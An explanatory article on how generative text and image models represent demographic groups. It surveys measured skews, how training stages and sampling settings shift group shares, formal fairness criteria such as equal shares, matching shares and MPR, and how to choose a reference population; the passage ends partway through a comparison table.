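# Fair representation of demographic groups in large generative models, and the limits of preference-based alignment

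## What it means for a generative model to represent a group

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other media after training on large collections of existing material. Large language models such as GPT-4 write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Both kinds often depict people, such as doctors in illustrations, characters in stories and imagined customers in product research. Fair representation concerns how these depictions treat social groups, such as women, older people or members of an ethnic minority. Developers commonly align a model, meaning they try to make it behave as people intend, by collecting human judgments of which of two outputs is better. These judgments are a limited guide to representation, which is mostly a property of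 many outputs taken together.

### The output distribution

An image model given the prompt "a photo of a doctor" twice will usually return two different pictures, because generation is partly random. The probability of each possible picture stays the same, and together these probabilities form the model's output distribution for that prompt. An outsider can observe this distribution only by running the prompt many times. A group share is the fraction of outputs that depict, or speak for, a given group.

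One picture of a male doctor shows nothing about fairness, because it could come from a model that never draws women as doctors or from one that draws them half the time. A thousand pictures would be enough to distinguish the two models. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images of people at work with four generations of Stable Diffusion. They put the margin of error for a share near one half at about 9.8 percentage points either way with 100 images, and the same formula gives about 3 points with 1,000. Men made up 76.4% of their images, which is 26.4 points above one half and well beyond either margin.

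How often a generative model depicts a group depends on both the model and the prompt. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, ran four plain prompts 400 times each on two commercial image generators. Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew women in 93.7% of its pictures, while GPT Image 1.5 drew men in 70.6%. Pooled, the pictures were 61.5% women, which hides the larger and opposite skews of the two models. GPT Image 1.5 drew men 99.2% of the time for "a human being" but 27.5% of the time for "someone".

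Some distributions have almost no spread. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had four language models write over 1.5 million short profiles of workers in 41 US occupations. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium gave every profile the same gender, though any one profile would look unremarkable to the person who asked for it. The gender did not always follow the stereotype. Women are 23% of American chefs in the labour statistics, yet all four models produced mostly female chefs.

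### Frequency, portrayal and voice

People use the word "representation" for at least three things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

The simplest sense of representation is how often a group appears in a model's outputs. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), which covers hospital jobs in six image models, reports that every nurse in the sample was a woman, and that in five of the six models 92–100% of the surgeons were men. The paper puts the share of women among surgeons in the United Kingdom at 17%. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) uses the term "erasure" to describe a group almost disappearing from a model's outputs.

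Portrayal is how well, and how variedly, a model depicts a group when the group does appear. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) generated 1,000 faces per racial group with Stable Diffusion XL and measured how much the faces in each group resembled one another. White faces varied most and Middle Eastern faces least; in the sample they inspected, the Middle Eastern men were all bearded and brown-skinned. They measured resemblance with their own race classifier, which may weigh racial cues more heavily than other differences between faces. Adding more Middle Eastern men to the output would not make their portrayal more varied. The same problem occurs in text. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes GPT-4 stories about Chinese characters that repeatedly brought up kung fu. Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026)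 proved in *Equalized Generative Treatment* that a model can hit its target group shares exactly while rendering one group with much less realism or variety than another.

A model can also represent a group through the opinions it expresses, even when no person appears in its output. To measure this, researchers put survey questions to a language model, record the probability of each answer, and compare the results with real people's answers. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) did this in *Position*, using questions from international surveys. They measured the distance between a model's answers and those of Americans, where 0 means identical distributions. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance rose from 0.36 before alignment training to 0.52 after it.

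This differs from the unfairness that discrimination law mostly deals with. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) separates allocational harm, the inequitable distribution of things like loans or jobs, from representational harm, the negative, stereotyped or otherwise unfair depiction of people based on their identity. A program that rejects women's job applications causes allocational harm. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) gives the example of an image search for "doctor" that returns mostly men, which is a representational harm. Nobody loses a job through the search result itself, but it may affect what people believe about who becomes a doctor.

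Whether a skewed group share causes harm is an empirical question. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, define representational harm as the real-world effect of a system's behaviour, so a skewed share is a possible cause of harm whose effect has to be shown. AlDahoul and colleagues tested for such an effect by showing American participants six generated faces and then asking for an estimate, such as the percentage of accountants who are men. They compared the answers with those of people who had seen no pictures. Varied faces reduced bias on all four questions. Uniform faces increased it on three, but had no significant effect on the fourth, which asked about the share of white people in a profession. It made no difference whether the label credited the pictures to AI or to an artist. Participants answered straight after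 viewing, so the experiment shows that estimates shifted but provides little evidence of how long the shift lasts.

### Where skew can enter

A finished product is the result of several stages of work, and a skewed group share can arise at any of them.

A model's representation of a group starts with its training data. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) searched Dolma, the text collection used to train the open language model OLMo 7B, and found that only 28 of 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. For images, in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the apparent gender of some 200 million people in a widely used collection of captioned pictures. How often each gender appeared with particular caption words predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in Stable Diffusion and in CLIP,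 a model that matches pictures to text.

That leaves a good part unexplained, and AlDahoul and colleagues argue that the model itself accounts for some of it. Men and women were equally common in their sample of Stable Diffusion's training pictures, yet 65% of the people Stable Diffusion XL drew for "a photo of a person" were men. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the sample pooled pictures with the keywords "man", "woman", "child", "face" and "person". The split could be even across the whole sample while most of the people in pictures captioned "person" were male.

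In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Sorensen and colleagues point out that this objective pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text. If a third of the writers answer a question one way, the model should come to give that answer about a third of the time. Models learn stereotypes the same way, and early in training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models gave a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than its opposite at more than 780 saved stages of training. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply within the first 7% of pretraining and stayed roughly level overall for the rest of training.

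Developers then turn the pretrained model into an assistant. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains it on example requests paired with good answers. Next comes preference training, in which raters see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. In the classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score individual outputs. They then adjust the language model towards outputs that score highly. A KL penalty grows as the language model moves away from the starting model (the version before preference training), to keep it from producing nonsense that scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the raters' choices without a separate reward model. In both forms, raters judge pairs of outputs and never see the model's overall distribution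 of outputs.

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) measured how these stages changed the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, whose developers published the model after each stage. The researchers asked for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating a gender. Compared with the pretrained model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after instruction tuning, 2.77 times after DPO, and 3.14 times after a final round of training on tasks whose answers a program can check. If the pretrained model had made half the workers in an occupation women, these increases would bring the share to about 70%, 73% and 76%.

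Most of the shift therefore happened before any preference training. The estimates for the later stages overlap too widely to be sure of their order. Part of the first jump may come from the prompt, which has to be worded differently for a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions. The instruction data do not easily explain the shift either, since female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men.

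These results are consistent with the stability that Yahia and colleagues found, because the two teams measured different things. In the OLMo 3 stories, women became more common across jobs, but the ranking of jobs by their share of women persisted, with carpenters and mechanics still by far the least likely to be women. Thaler and colleagues found much the same in the older OLMo 7B, where tuning reduced the underrepresentation of women but left the stereotyped associations in place.

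Sampling settings can change a group's share even after training is finished. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature sharpens or flattens these probabilities before the program draws a token. In the usual formula, which Gadhia and colleagues give, the program divides each token's raw score by the temperature. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescaling the results so they sum to 1.

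Suppose a story about a doctor has reached a point where the next word is "he" with probability 0.6 or "she" with probability 0.4. At temperature 1 the split stays 60/40. At temperature 0.5 each probability is squared, giving 0.36 and 0.16, and dividing by their sum, 0.52, makes the split about 69/31. At 0.2 it is 88/12. If the program always picks the most likely token, as developers often choose when they want repeatable answers, every doctor is "he". The share of women among the doctors has then fallen from 40% to zero without any change to the model itself.

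Real stories indicate a character's gender through names and other details as well as pronouns, so the effect is less clear-cut in practice. In the OLMo 3 stories, higher temperatures lowered the odds of a female character, as expected wherever "she" is the more likely choice. Thaler and colleagues found that sampling settings had little effect on the pretrained OLMo 7B and a larger effect on its tuned versions.

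Last, a company's software may rewrite the user's prompt before the model receives it, for example by adding an ethnicity the user never typed. Users do not normally see the altered prompt. An outside audit of a commercial system measures the combined result of all the stages, so Balestrio's figure of 93.7% women cannot be traced to any one of them.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Opinions add a further complication because it is unclear what a model should do when people disagree. Sorensen and colleagues introduced three now-common terms for the possibilities. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. In this hypothetical city, 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep access as it is.

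Under Overton pluralism, a model sets out the range of reasonable views in a single answer. The term is named after the "Overton window", which in political science means the ideas that the public regards as acceptable at a given time. The model would describe all three positions in one reply, and would still do so if the residents had split 80/15/5.

Steerable pluralism means that the model faithfully adopts a perspective when asked to. If a user tells it to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, its reasoning should consistently follow from that priority.

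A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as the population does. In a hundred separate runs, about fifty replies would favour broad expansion, thirty exemptions and twenty no change, though each reply could be entirely one-sided.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that each approach has a weakness. An Overton answer requires somebody to decide which views are reasonable, and a poor decision produces false balance. Steering a model by broad labels can caricature the people they describe. A distributional model repeats harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and it is far from obvious whose opinions a general-purpose assistant should match.

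People who complain that a model does not represent them are usually asking for something distributional. For example, the complaint that image generators draw too few female surgeons is about shares over many pictures, so a single picture with one surgeon of each gender would not answer it. The term "distributional" fits imperfectly, because someone who wants men and women to appear equally often, whatever the workforce looks like, cares about the distribution but does not want it to match a population's. Complaints about caricature are about how a group is portrayed, and none of the three terms covers them well.

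A distributional claim must also specify which people it describes. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case of two equal-sized groups, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that reverses these figures still reports the correct overall support of 50%, but it misrepresents both groups.

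## Criteria for how often each group should appear

Whether a group's share is skewed depends on the target, which might be equal numbers of men and women or the make-up of the workforce. Researchers have turned both targets into formal criteria and added others for models that must infer a person's group and for groups that overlap.

### Equal shares and matching shares

The equal shares criterion requires every group to appear equally often in a model's outputs. The matching shares criterion requires each group to appear as often as it does in a reference distribution, such as census figures. Vérine and colleagues found no standard names for these criteria, so they called them equalized generative odds and matching generative odds.

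Outputs rarely hit a target exactly, so both definitions include a tolerance, δ. Let q(a) be the fraction of outputs that depict group a, and let r(a) be that group's fraction of the reference distribution. A model satisfies:

- equal shares if |q(a) − q(b)| ≤ δ for every pair of groups a and b;
- matching shares if |q(a) − r(a)| ≤ δ for every group a.

The same tolerance δ can be stricter under one criterion than under the other, because equal shares compares groups with each other while matching shares compares each group with its own target. With two groups and δ = 0.10, equal shares allows women to make up 45–55% of the people depicted, while matching shares with a half-and-half reference allows 40–60%.

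*Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval* (Oesterling, Verdun and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2015 count by Kay, Matuszek and Munson, made before image generators were in common use. Women were 28% of American chief executives but only 10% of the top 100 Google image results for "CEO". Equal representation would have required 50% women and proportional representation 28%, so no set of results could have met both criteria. The actual results met neither, with men and women 80 percentage points apart and women 18 points below their share of the job.

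If an image generator draws women as 28% of chief executives, it matches the workforce exactly, but the shares of men and women differ by 44 points. Drawing women as 50% makes the shares equal but exceeds their share in the workforce by 22 points. No share satisfies both criteria unless the tolerance is at least 0.147. Such a loose tolerance would make the workforce criterion nearly meaningless, since women could be anywhere from 13% to 43% of the chief executives.

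Giving every group an equal share conflicts with matching a reference distribution unless the groups are equally common in that distribution. Equal shares are a special case of matching shares, so the disagreement is largely about which population to use as the reference.

A fixed tolerance is also too loose for small groups. With δ = 0.05, a group that makes up 4% of the reference can be missing from the outputs entirely without violating the matching-shares criterion. Preventing this requires a tolerance that shrinks with group size. Neither criterion covers how well a model portrays the people it depicts.

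### When the input leaves the group open

Some programs fill in what is missing from a picture of a real person. Upsampling programs, for example, turn a small, blurry photograph into a sharp one. In 2020 one of them, PULSE, turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. The overall share of each group in its outputs is not enough to judge such a program, because each output should also match the person in the original picture.

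*Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2021) proposes three criteria in response to this case. In the formulas below, x is the original picture, y is the blurred version that the program receives, and x̂ is the program's reconstruction.

| Criterion | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Representation demographic parity | Pr(x̂ in a, given x in a) is the same for every group a | Members of every group have the same chance of being shown as members of that group |
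| Proportional representation | Pr(x̂ in a) = Pr(x in a) for every group a | Each group is as common among the reconstructions as among the originals |
| Conditional proportional representation | Pr(x̂ in a, given y) = Pr(x in a, given y) for every group a and input y | The same holds among the people whose pictures blur to the same input |

Proportional representation requires each group's share of the output to match its share of the program's users. The conditional version is stricter because it applies this to each input. If 70% of the original images that produce a certain blurred image show white people, then 70% of the reconstructions from that blurred image should too. A program that always gives the same output for the same input cannot do this, so the output has to be partly random.

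An upsampling program that maximizes accuracy can violate these criteria, as Jalal and colleagues show with cats and dogs. Suppose 80% of the animals are dogs, and the images are so blurred that a cat is only twice as likely as a dog to produce even the most cat-like input. The probability that such an input shows a dog is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2), or two thirds, and it is higher for every other input. A program that returns the most likely animal will therefore always return a dog.

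PULSE came close to this in practice. The researchers gave it 125 cat images and 500 dog images, each reduced to 8 by 8 pixels, and an image model trained on the same mix of animals. It turned 101 cats into dogs and 10 dogs into cats, so cats made up 5% of its outputs, compared with 20% of its inputs.

Their alternative, posterior sampling, draws at random from all the originals that could have produced the blur, weighting each by its probability. On the same test it turned 70 cats into dogs and 59 dogs into cats. Cats made up 18% of the outputs, close to their true share.

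Posterior sampling got 56% of the cats wrong but only 12% of the dogs. It came close to proportional representation but fell far short of representation demographic parity, and no program could have fully met both criteria. If a program reconstructs 90% of each species correctly from a set that is 80% dogs and 20% cats, dogs lose 8 percentage points to errors and gain 2 from cats reconstructed as dogs, so they make up 74% of the output. Whenever one group is larger than all the others combined, equal error rates make it lose more than it can gain. Jalal and colleagues prove that the two criteria cannot both hold if such a majority exists and the inputs do not perfectly distinguish it from everyone else.

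Conditional proportional representation implies proportional representation, because shares that are right for every input are also right on average. It also makes errors symmetric, so that as many cats become dogs as dogs become cats. This is because, for any given blurred image, the original and the reconstruction are independent draws from the same distribution, so swapping them does not change the probabilities. When two groups are of equal size, symmetric errors mean equal error rates, and all three criteria hold. When groups are of unequal size, a developer can still achieve representation demographic parity by changing the weight that posterior sampling gives to each group, but proportional representation then no longer holds.

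A developer who aims for parity has to decide what the groups are. Suppose a model reconstructs 80% of South Asian people as South Asian and 5% as East Asian, and 80% of East Asian people as East Asian and 5% as South Asian. Parity among South Asian, East Asian and white people then requires it to reconstruct 80% of white people as white. If the categories are just Asian and white, the required figure is 85%, because confusing one Asian group with the other no longer counts as an error. The model cannot achieve parity under both groupings. Jalal and colleagues prove that only perfect reconstruction achieves parity for every possible grouping, whereas posterior sampling achieves conditional proportional representation for every grouping without needing the groups to be specified. They regard this as a major advantage, since racial categories are contested and vary from place to place.

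They also acknowledge that a minority always has the higher error rate, because symmetric errors are equal in number for each group. They attribute this to their philosophical choice to treat individuals equally, while some people hold that historically oppressed groups should get particular attention.

Representation demographic parity has a different weakness, which is that a program can satisfy it while overrepresenting one group. *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that reconstructs half of each group correctly and turns the incorrect half of every other group into members of one favoured group. The program would satisfy parity perfectly, but with seven groups of equal size, the favoured group would make up half of the outputs instead of a seventh.

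Laszkiewicz and colleagues then tested five upsampling methods, including PULSE and posterior sampling. They trained each method once on faces split about evenly among seven racial categories and once on a set in which over 80% of the faces were white. The test set had 200 faces per category. Statistical tests rejected both parity and proportional representation for all five methods, even after balanced training.

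The failures varied widely in size. For DDRM, a method built on a diffusion model (which makes pictures by removing noise step by step), the largest gap between a category's share and one seventh was 41 points after skewed training and 6 points after balanced training. For posterior sampling, the gaps were 10 and 8 points. A tolerance of 7 points would let DDRM pass after balanced training. Some of the remaining gap may be measurement error, because Laszkiewicz and colleagues identified race with a classifier that is right about 71% of the time. The guarantee for posterior sampling assumes that the model has learned the population its users come from, so it did not apply after skewed training.

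The same team also proposed that when an input contains no information about group, its reconstructions should show every category equally often. To make such inputs, they averaged many faces and shrank the result to 4 by 4 pixels. They then generated 100 reconstructions of each input. When DDRM was trained on skewed data, about 94% of its reconstructions belonged to a single category.

When an input gives no clue about a person's group, conditional proportional representation requires each group to appear in proportion to its share of the population, while Laszkiewicz and colleagues call for all groups to appear equally often.

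A text prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" is much like the featureless blur. There is no original image to recover, so nobody can say whether a particular picture shows the right group, and representation demographic parity has no meaning. Conditional proportional representation becomes matching shares for each prompt, and the proposal for uninformative inputs becomes equal shares. The choice for ordinary image generators is therefore again between these two basic criteria.

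### Multi-Group Proportional Representation

Both basic criteria start from a list of groups. A developer who checks gender and then race may find each one balanced and still miss that the model never draws Black men. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since 27 yes-or-no attributes produce about 134 million combinations. Oesterling and colleagues introduced Multi-Group Proportional Representation (MPR) to address this problem in image search. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (Jung, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to image generators.

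MPR starts from a function c that gives every picture a number, for example +1 if the person is a woman and −1 otherwise. One averages c over the model's outputs and over the reference distribution, and takes the difference. MPR is the largest difference that any function in a chosen class C can produce:

MPR = max over c in C of | average of c over outputs − average of c over reference |

A score of 0 means that every function in the class has the same average over the outputs as over the reference. If the functions take only the values +1 and −1, the highest possible score is 2. Suppose the function is +1 for women and −1 for everyone else, and women make up 30% of the people in the outputs and 50% in the reference. The averages are −0.4 and 0, so the score is 0.4, which is twice the gap in shares. MPR tests for equal shares if all groups are equally common in the reference, and for shares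 that match the population's if the reference comes from, say, a census.

The class of functions determines how finely MPR divides people. Jung and colleagues mostly use decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no questions to a picture and then return +1 or −1. A tree's depth is the number of questions in the series. A tree of depth one can divide pictures by gender or by race, while a tree of depth two can use both and so single out Black women.

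For these trees, the pictures can be sorted using as many attributes as the tree has levels, with one cell for each combination of answers. The total variation distance between outputs and reference is half the sum of the absolute differences between their cell shares. MPR, the largest difference, is twice the largest total variation distance that any choice of attributes gives. This holds because the best tree returns +1 for every cell that is more common in the outputs than in the reference and −1 for every cell that is rarer, so the absolute differences are added together.

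Consider a model whose outputs are half white men and half Black women, with a reference in which four cells are equally common.

| Cell | Outputs | Reference | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 50% | 25% | 0.25 |
| White women | 0% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Black men | 0% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Black women | 50% | 25% | 0.25 |

At depth one, MPR is 0 because half of the people are women and half are Black, as in the reference. At depth two, the absolute differences in group shares add up to 1.0, so the total variation distance is 0.5 and MPR is 1.0. The tree that gives this value returns +1 for white men and Black women and −1 for everyone else. Its average is 1 over the outputs and 0 over the reference.

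As an alternative to deeper trees, Jung and colleagues also use linear functions, which multiply each of a person's attributes by a weight and add the results. These take little computation even with many attributes, but a linear function of gender and race would give this model a score of 0, because the score would again depend only on the overall shares of women and of Black people.

Depth also made a difference with real models. Jung and colleagues had models generate portraits of subjects including a "terrorist" and a "thug", and compared the results with a set of photographs balanced by gender, age and race. For "terrorist", Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.48 at depth one, where the largest gap was in the share of people who looked Middle Eastern, and 0.79 at depth three, where the tree used the attributes male, Indian and Middle Eastern. For "thug", the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored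 0.81 at depth one and 0.84 at depth three, so nearly all of the imbalance was already visible in a single attribute, being Black. The attributes in the best tree show an auditor where the imbalance lies, and the score shows how large it is.

Finer groups require more pictures. With few pictures per cell, the shares vary by chance, and MPR adds up the deviations. By a rough calculation, a perfectly balanced model compared with an exactly known reference would still have an average score of about 0.08 for two equal cells and 0.21 for eight, given 100 pictures in total. With 1,000 pictures, the averages fall to about 0.03 and 0.07. Searching for the worst set of attributes raises the scores further because it selects the set with the largest chance deviation.

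Jung and colleagues derived a general bound on the error, which grows with the richness of the function class and shrinks with the number of pictures. They checked it on portraits of chief executives from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Treating the score from 5,000 pictures as the truth, they repeated the measurement 30 times with smaller samples. The largest error fell as they added pictures and was larger for deeper trees. An auditor therefore has to choose between a coarse measurement that may miss an intersectional group and a fine one that needs more pictures. Scores from different tree depths or sample sizes are not directly comparable.

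MPR also allows a different reference for each prompt. Jung and colleagues give the example of an athlete at the 2022 FIFA World Cup, where a shortage of women in the pictures is not a flaw because it was a men's tournament. They tested the idea with the prompt "A photo of a computer programmer for the ENIAC", an early American computer that six women programmed in the 1940s.

Generated pictures of the ENIAC's programmers were scored on gender alone, once against equal shares and once against the top 100 Google Images results for the same prompt, with lower scores meaning a closer match. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew too many men by either standard, scoring 0.40 against equal shares and 0.69 against the search results. FairDiffusion, which steers the same model towards gender balance, scored 0.03 against equal shares but 0.32 against the search results, so its nearly balanced pictures still misrepresented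 who programmed the ENIAC.

The historical reference included more men than parts of the paper suggest. Jung and colleagues describe the search results as mostly women in one place and solely women in another. By their formula, a balanced model would score 1.0 against an all-women reference, but the reported scores fit a reference of about 65% women. The test still shows that a model can represent groups equally and miss a contextual target, but it understates how far a balanced model is from the six women who did the work.

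### Representative generation

The criteria so far describe a finished model. Theorists have separately studied whether any procedure could learn to produce new, correct outputs while keeping the groups in proportion. Their work builds on a learning model that Kleinberg and Mullainathan proposed in 2024. In this model, a "language" is any infinite set of acceptable outputs, such as all valid programs in Java. An opponent secretly picks one language from a known collection and reveals its members one at a time. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, everything it produces is new and belongs to the chosen language.

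A generator can succeed in this sense and still be very one-sided. Peale, Raman and Reingold (2025), in *Representative Language Generation*, give the example of a generator that sees pictures of many animals and produces only new pictures of cats. They therefore require the generator to state, at every step, a probability for each possible output, and they compare these probabilities with the examples seen so far. A generator is α-representative if, for every group A and at every step,

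| probability of producing a member of A − fraction of distinct examples that belong to A | ≤ α

This criterion matches each group's share of the outputs to its share of the examples, within a tolerance α. If the examples are split equally among cats, dogs and rabbits, the outputs must be close to an even mix. If 95% of the people in the examples are men, the share of men in the outputs must also be close to 95%, so the criterion preserves any skew in the data.

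A generator could easily be representative by repeating its examples in the right proportions, but being representative is harder when its outputs must also be new and valid. Peale and colleagues require representation from the first step but validity only eventually, because a generator can always check its proportions against the examples but may be unable to check whether an output is valid.

What a generator can achieve depends on how many languages and groups there are. A collection is countable if one can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the numbering never ends.

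| Languages | Groups | When every output becomes new and valid |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many | Finitely many, without overlap | After a number of distinct examples that is the same for all the languages |
| Countably many | Finitely many, without overlap | After a number of distinct examples that depends on the language |
| Countably many | Countably many, possibly overlapping, with a limit on groups that can run out | Eventually, at a point that also depends on the order of the examples |

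The main obstacle is that a group can run out of new valid members. Suppose one of two groups has only ten valid members, and α is 0.05. Once the opponent has revealed all ten, the generator can produce nothing new from that group. After 400 distinct examples, however, those ten are at most 2.5% of the examples revealed, and the generator can leave the group out without exceeding the tolerance. The proof for finite collections relies on this. In effect, the generator succeeds by ignoring a group once it is a small enough part of the data. A fixed tolerance creates the same loophole for small groups under matching shares.

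With infinitely many groups, waiting for more examples may not help. Let α be one half, and let the groups have 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on members. If the opponent reveals them group by group, then after the group of eight the generator has seen 14 examples, and 57% of them belong to a group with no unseen members. The generator must either leave that group out and miss the target by more than one half, or repeat an old example. The same happens at the end of every group. This example has only one language and every possible output is valid, so generation would be trivial without the representation requirement. Peale and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that the groups and overlaps with finitely many valid members together contain only finitely many valid outputs.

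Even two groups can make the task harder. Suppose the outputs are integers, and every language in the collection includes zero and all the negative numbers but a different set of positive ones. Without a representation requirement, the generator can produce new negative numbers forever without making a mistake. If all the examples are positive, a representative generator must also produce positive numbers, which requires identifying the language the examples come from. Peale and colleagues prove that for some collections like this, no fixed number of examples is enough for all the languages.

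Charikar and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Pareto-optimal Non-uniform Language Generation*, studied how quickly a generator can succeed. No generator can be as fast as possible for every language at once, so they looked for one that could get faster on any language only by getting slower on another. They achieved this for any finite part of a countable collection of languages. Their result also holds under the representation requirement when there are finitely many groups and the groups do not overlap.

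All these results show that a suitable generator exists, but not that a computer could run it. For ordinary generation, Kleinberg and Mullainathan had shown that a generator needs only finitely many membership queries at each step, each checking whether a particular output belongs to a given language. Peale and colleagues also allowed queries about groups, but found that for any α below one half, no single deterministic procedure that relies on such queries works in every case, even when each case involves only one language and two groups.

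Each query gives the generator information about a single output, but not about how many others there are. Suppose half of the examples come from group 1, and every new output the generator asks about belongs to group 2. Group 1 may have no new members left, or it may have infinitely many that the generator has not yet asked about, and no finite number of queries can determine which. If the generator guesses at a member of group 1, the guess may be invalid, and if it produces only members of group 2, it misses the target by at least one half. The proof constructs a language and an order of examples that put the generator in this position at every step.

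The result concerns the worst case, in which an opponent chooses the examples to cause as much trouble as possible. It also depends on the possibility that a group will run out of new valid members. Peale and colleagues note that membership queries are enough again if every group has either no valid members or infinitely many, because a generator that keeps searching a group with valid members will always find a new one.

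## Choosing the population that outputs are compared with

Someone has to choose a reference distribution before a formula can measure how far a model's outputs are from it. Jung and colleagues call this choice a main challenge of their method. Their possible sources range from a photo collection balanced by race, gender and age to American labour statistics and United Nations population figures, and the same model could match one closely and another poorly. The choice depends largely on what one thinks a generated picture or story is for.

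### Equal shares and current figures

The main argument for equal shares is that portrayals shape ambitions. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research finding that people who do not see themselves represented in a profession are less likely to think they could enter it, and that role models who defy a stereotype increase motivation and confidence. If generated people affect viewers as role models do, a model that rarely draws female executives may discourage women from becoming executives.

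The argument depends heavily on that "if". The experiment by AlDahoul and colleagues showed that generated faces change people's estimates of who does a job, but not that they change which job people want. The argument could also support targets other than equal numbers. Where women hold 28% of the posts, drawing them 40% of the time might encourage as many people as drawing them 50% of the time. Equal shares are more practical in one respect, because they require only a list of groups and no other statistics.

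Critics object that equal shares can mislead. Van der Linden and colleagues mention "diversity washing", in which pictures suggest more inclusiveness than the real proportions support. A company run almost entirely by men could fill its annual report with pictures of mixed-gender boardrooms, and readers might conclude that there was nothing left to fix. A defender of equal shares can reply that a person who requests a picture of a chief executive wants an illustration and is not asking what percentage of chief executives are women. This reply is good for a single illustration but poor when a company generates a thousand customer profiles and designs a product around them.

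The case for using current population or workforce figures is strongest when generated profiles stand in for real people. Designers and researchers already use profiles this way, and a wrong mix can lead to wrong decisions. Van der Linden and colleagues compared their generated profiles of American workers with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. On average, White workers were underrepresented by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, while Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 points and Asian workers by 12.

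All four gaps are errors if the standard is accuracy, but not necessarily if each of the four groups should make up a quarter of the outputs. White people are a large majority of American workers, so drawing fewer of them than their share of the workforce mostly moves the outputs towards equal shares. Black workers are well under a quarter of the workforce, so drawing fewer of them than their share leaves the outputs short of both the workforce figure and a quarter.

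Workforce figures also record the results of past exclusion, and a model that reproduces them can make those results look natural. Van der Linden and colleagues therefore treat the labour statistics as a description, not an ideal. Nizam and Davis (*Who Defines Fairness?*, 2026) accept occupational statistics as a possible target but reject arrest records for "a person suspected of a crime", because arrests partly reflect how the police work. They reject poverty rates for "someone struggling financially" on similar grounds.

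People who favor matching current statistics can answer that anyone can check a published figure, and that matching it spares developers from deciding what society ought to look like. The second point is only partly right, because a developer who matches job statistics but not arrest statistics is still judging which facts pictures should reflect, even if most people would agree with that judgment.

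### Training data, history and the user's own target

A third option is to keep the group shares found in the training data. On this view, a model summarizes what people have written and photographed, and a developer who deliberately changes the proportions replaces that record with personal values.

A collection of web pages is not a sample of any population. Balestri cites research that found stronger gender bias in online images than in the text around them, on sites including Google, Wikipedia and IMDb. Developers also change the collection before training starts. According to Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025), the company filtered out low-quality and unsafe pictures, removed AI-generated ones, gave less weight to near-duplicates and had its Gemini models write new captions. Any of these steps could change how often a group appears, so there is no unaltered record for the model to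 reproduce.

Comparing outputs with the training data is still useful for finding the cause of a skew, because it shows how much of the skew the model or its later tuning added. This does not mean that the outputs should match the data.

Historical fact is the least disputed reference, because a prompt that names a time and place largely determines who should appear. Jung and colleagues suggest that one may want equal numbers of men and women among chief executives but not a racially diverse group of German soldiers in 1943. One practical problem is that the historical record can be incomplete or misleading. Surviving photographs leave out people whom nobody thought to photograph, and in the ENIAC test the search results used as the historical standard did not match the six women who programmed the machine. Another is that many prompts are only partly historical, such as a request for a Viking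 for a fantasy game. In those cases users can specify the kinds of people they want, and historical fact remains the default when they don't.

Nizam and Davis would let users declare a target for each prompt, such as equal shares, statistics for one country or worldwide statistics. They argue that people can reasonably disagree about the right mix, so a system should state its target openly and let others check the outputs against it.

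This shifts the disagreement but doesn't settle it. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that someone could use the same control to exclude a group. They also warn that the language model their system uses to look up the statistics may get them wrong. They record the target, its sources and a confidence score so that a bad target is at least visible. But most people who want a picture of a doctor will probably never open such a setting, so the developer must still choose what they get.

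### Three prompts under five references

The five references give similar results for some prompts and very different results for others. The table shows what each gives for a chief executive, a nurse in Lagos and a German soldier in the Second World War.

| Reference | "A CEO" | "A nurse in Lagos" | "A German soldier in 1943" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Half women, with every listed racial group equally common | Half men; with a worldwide list of racial groups, most nurses would not be Black | Half women; with the same list, most soldiers would not be white |
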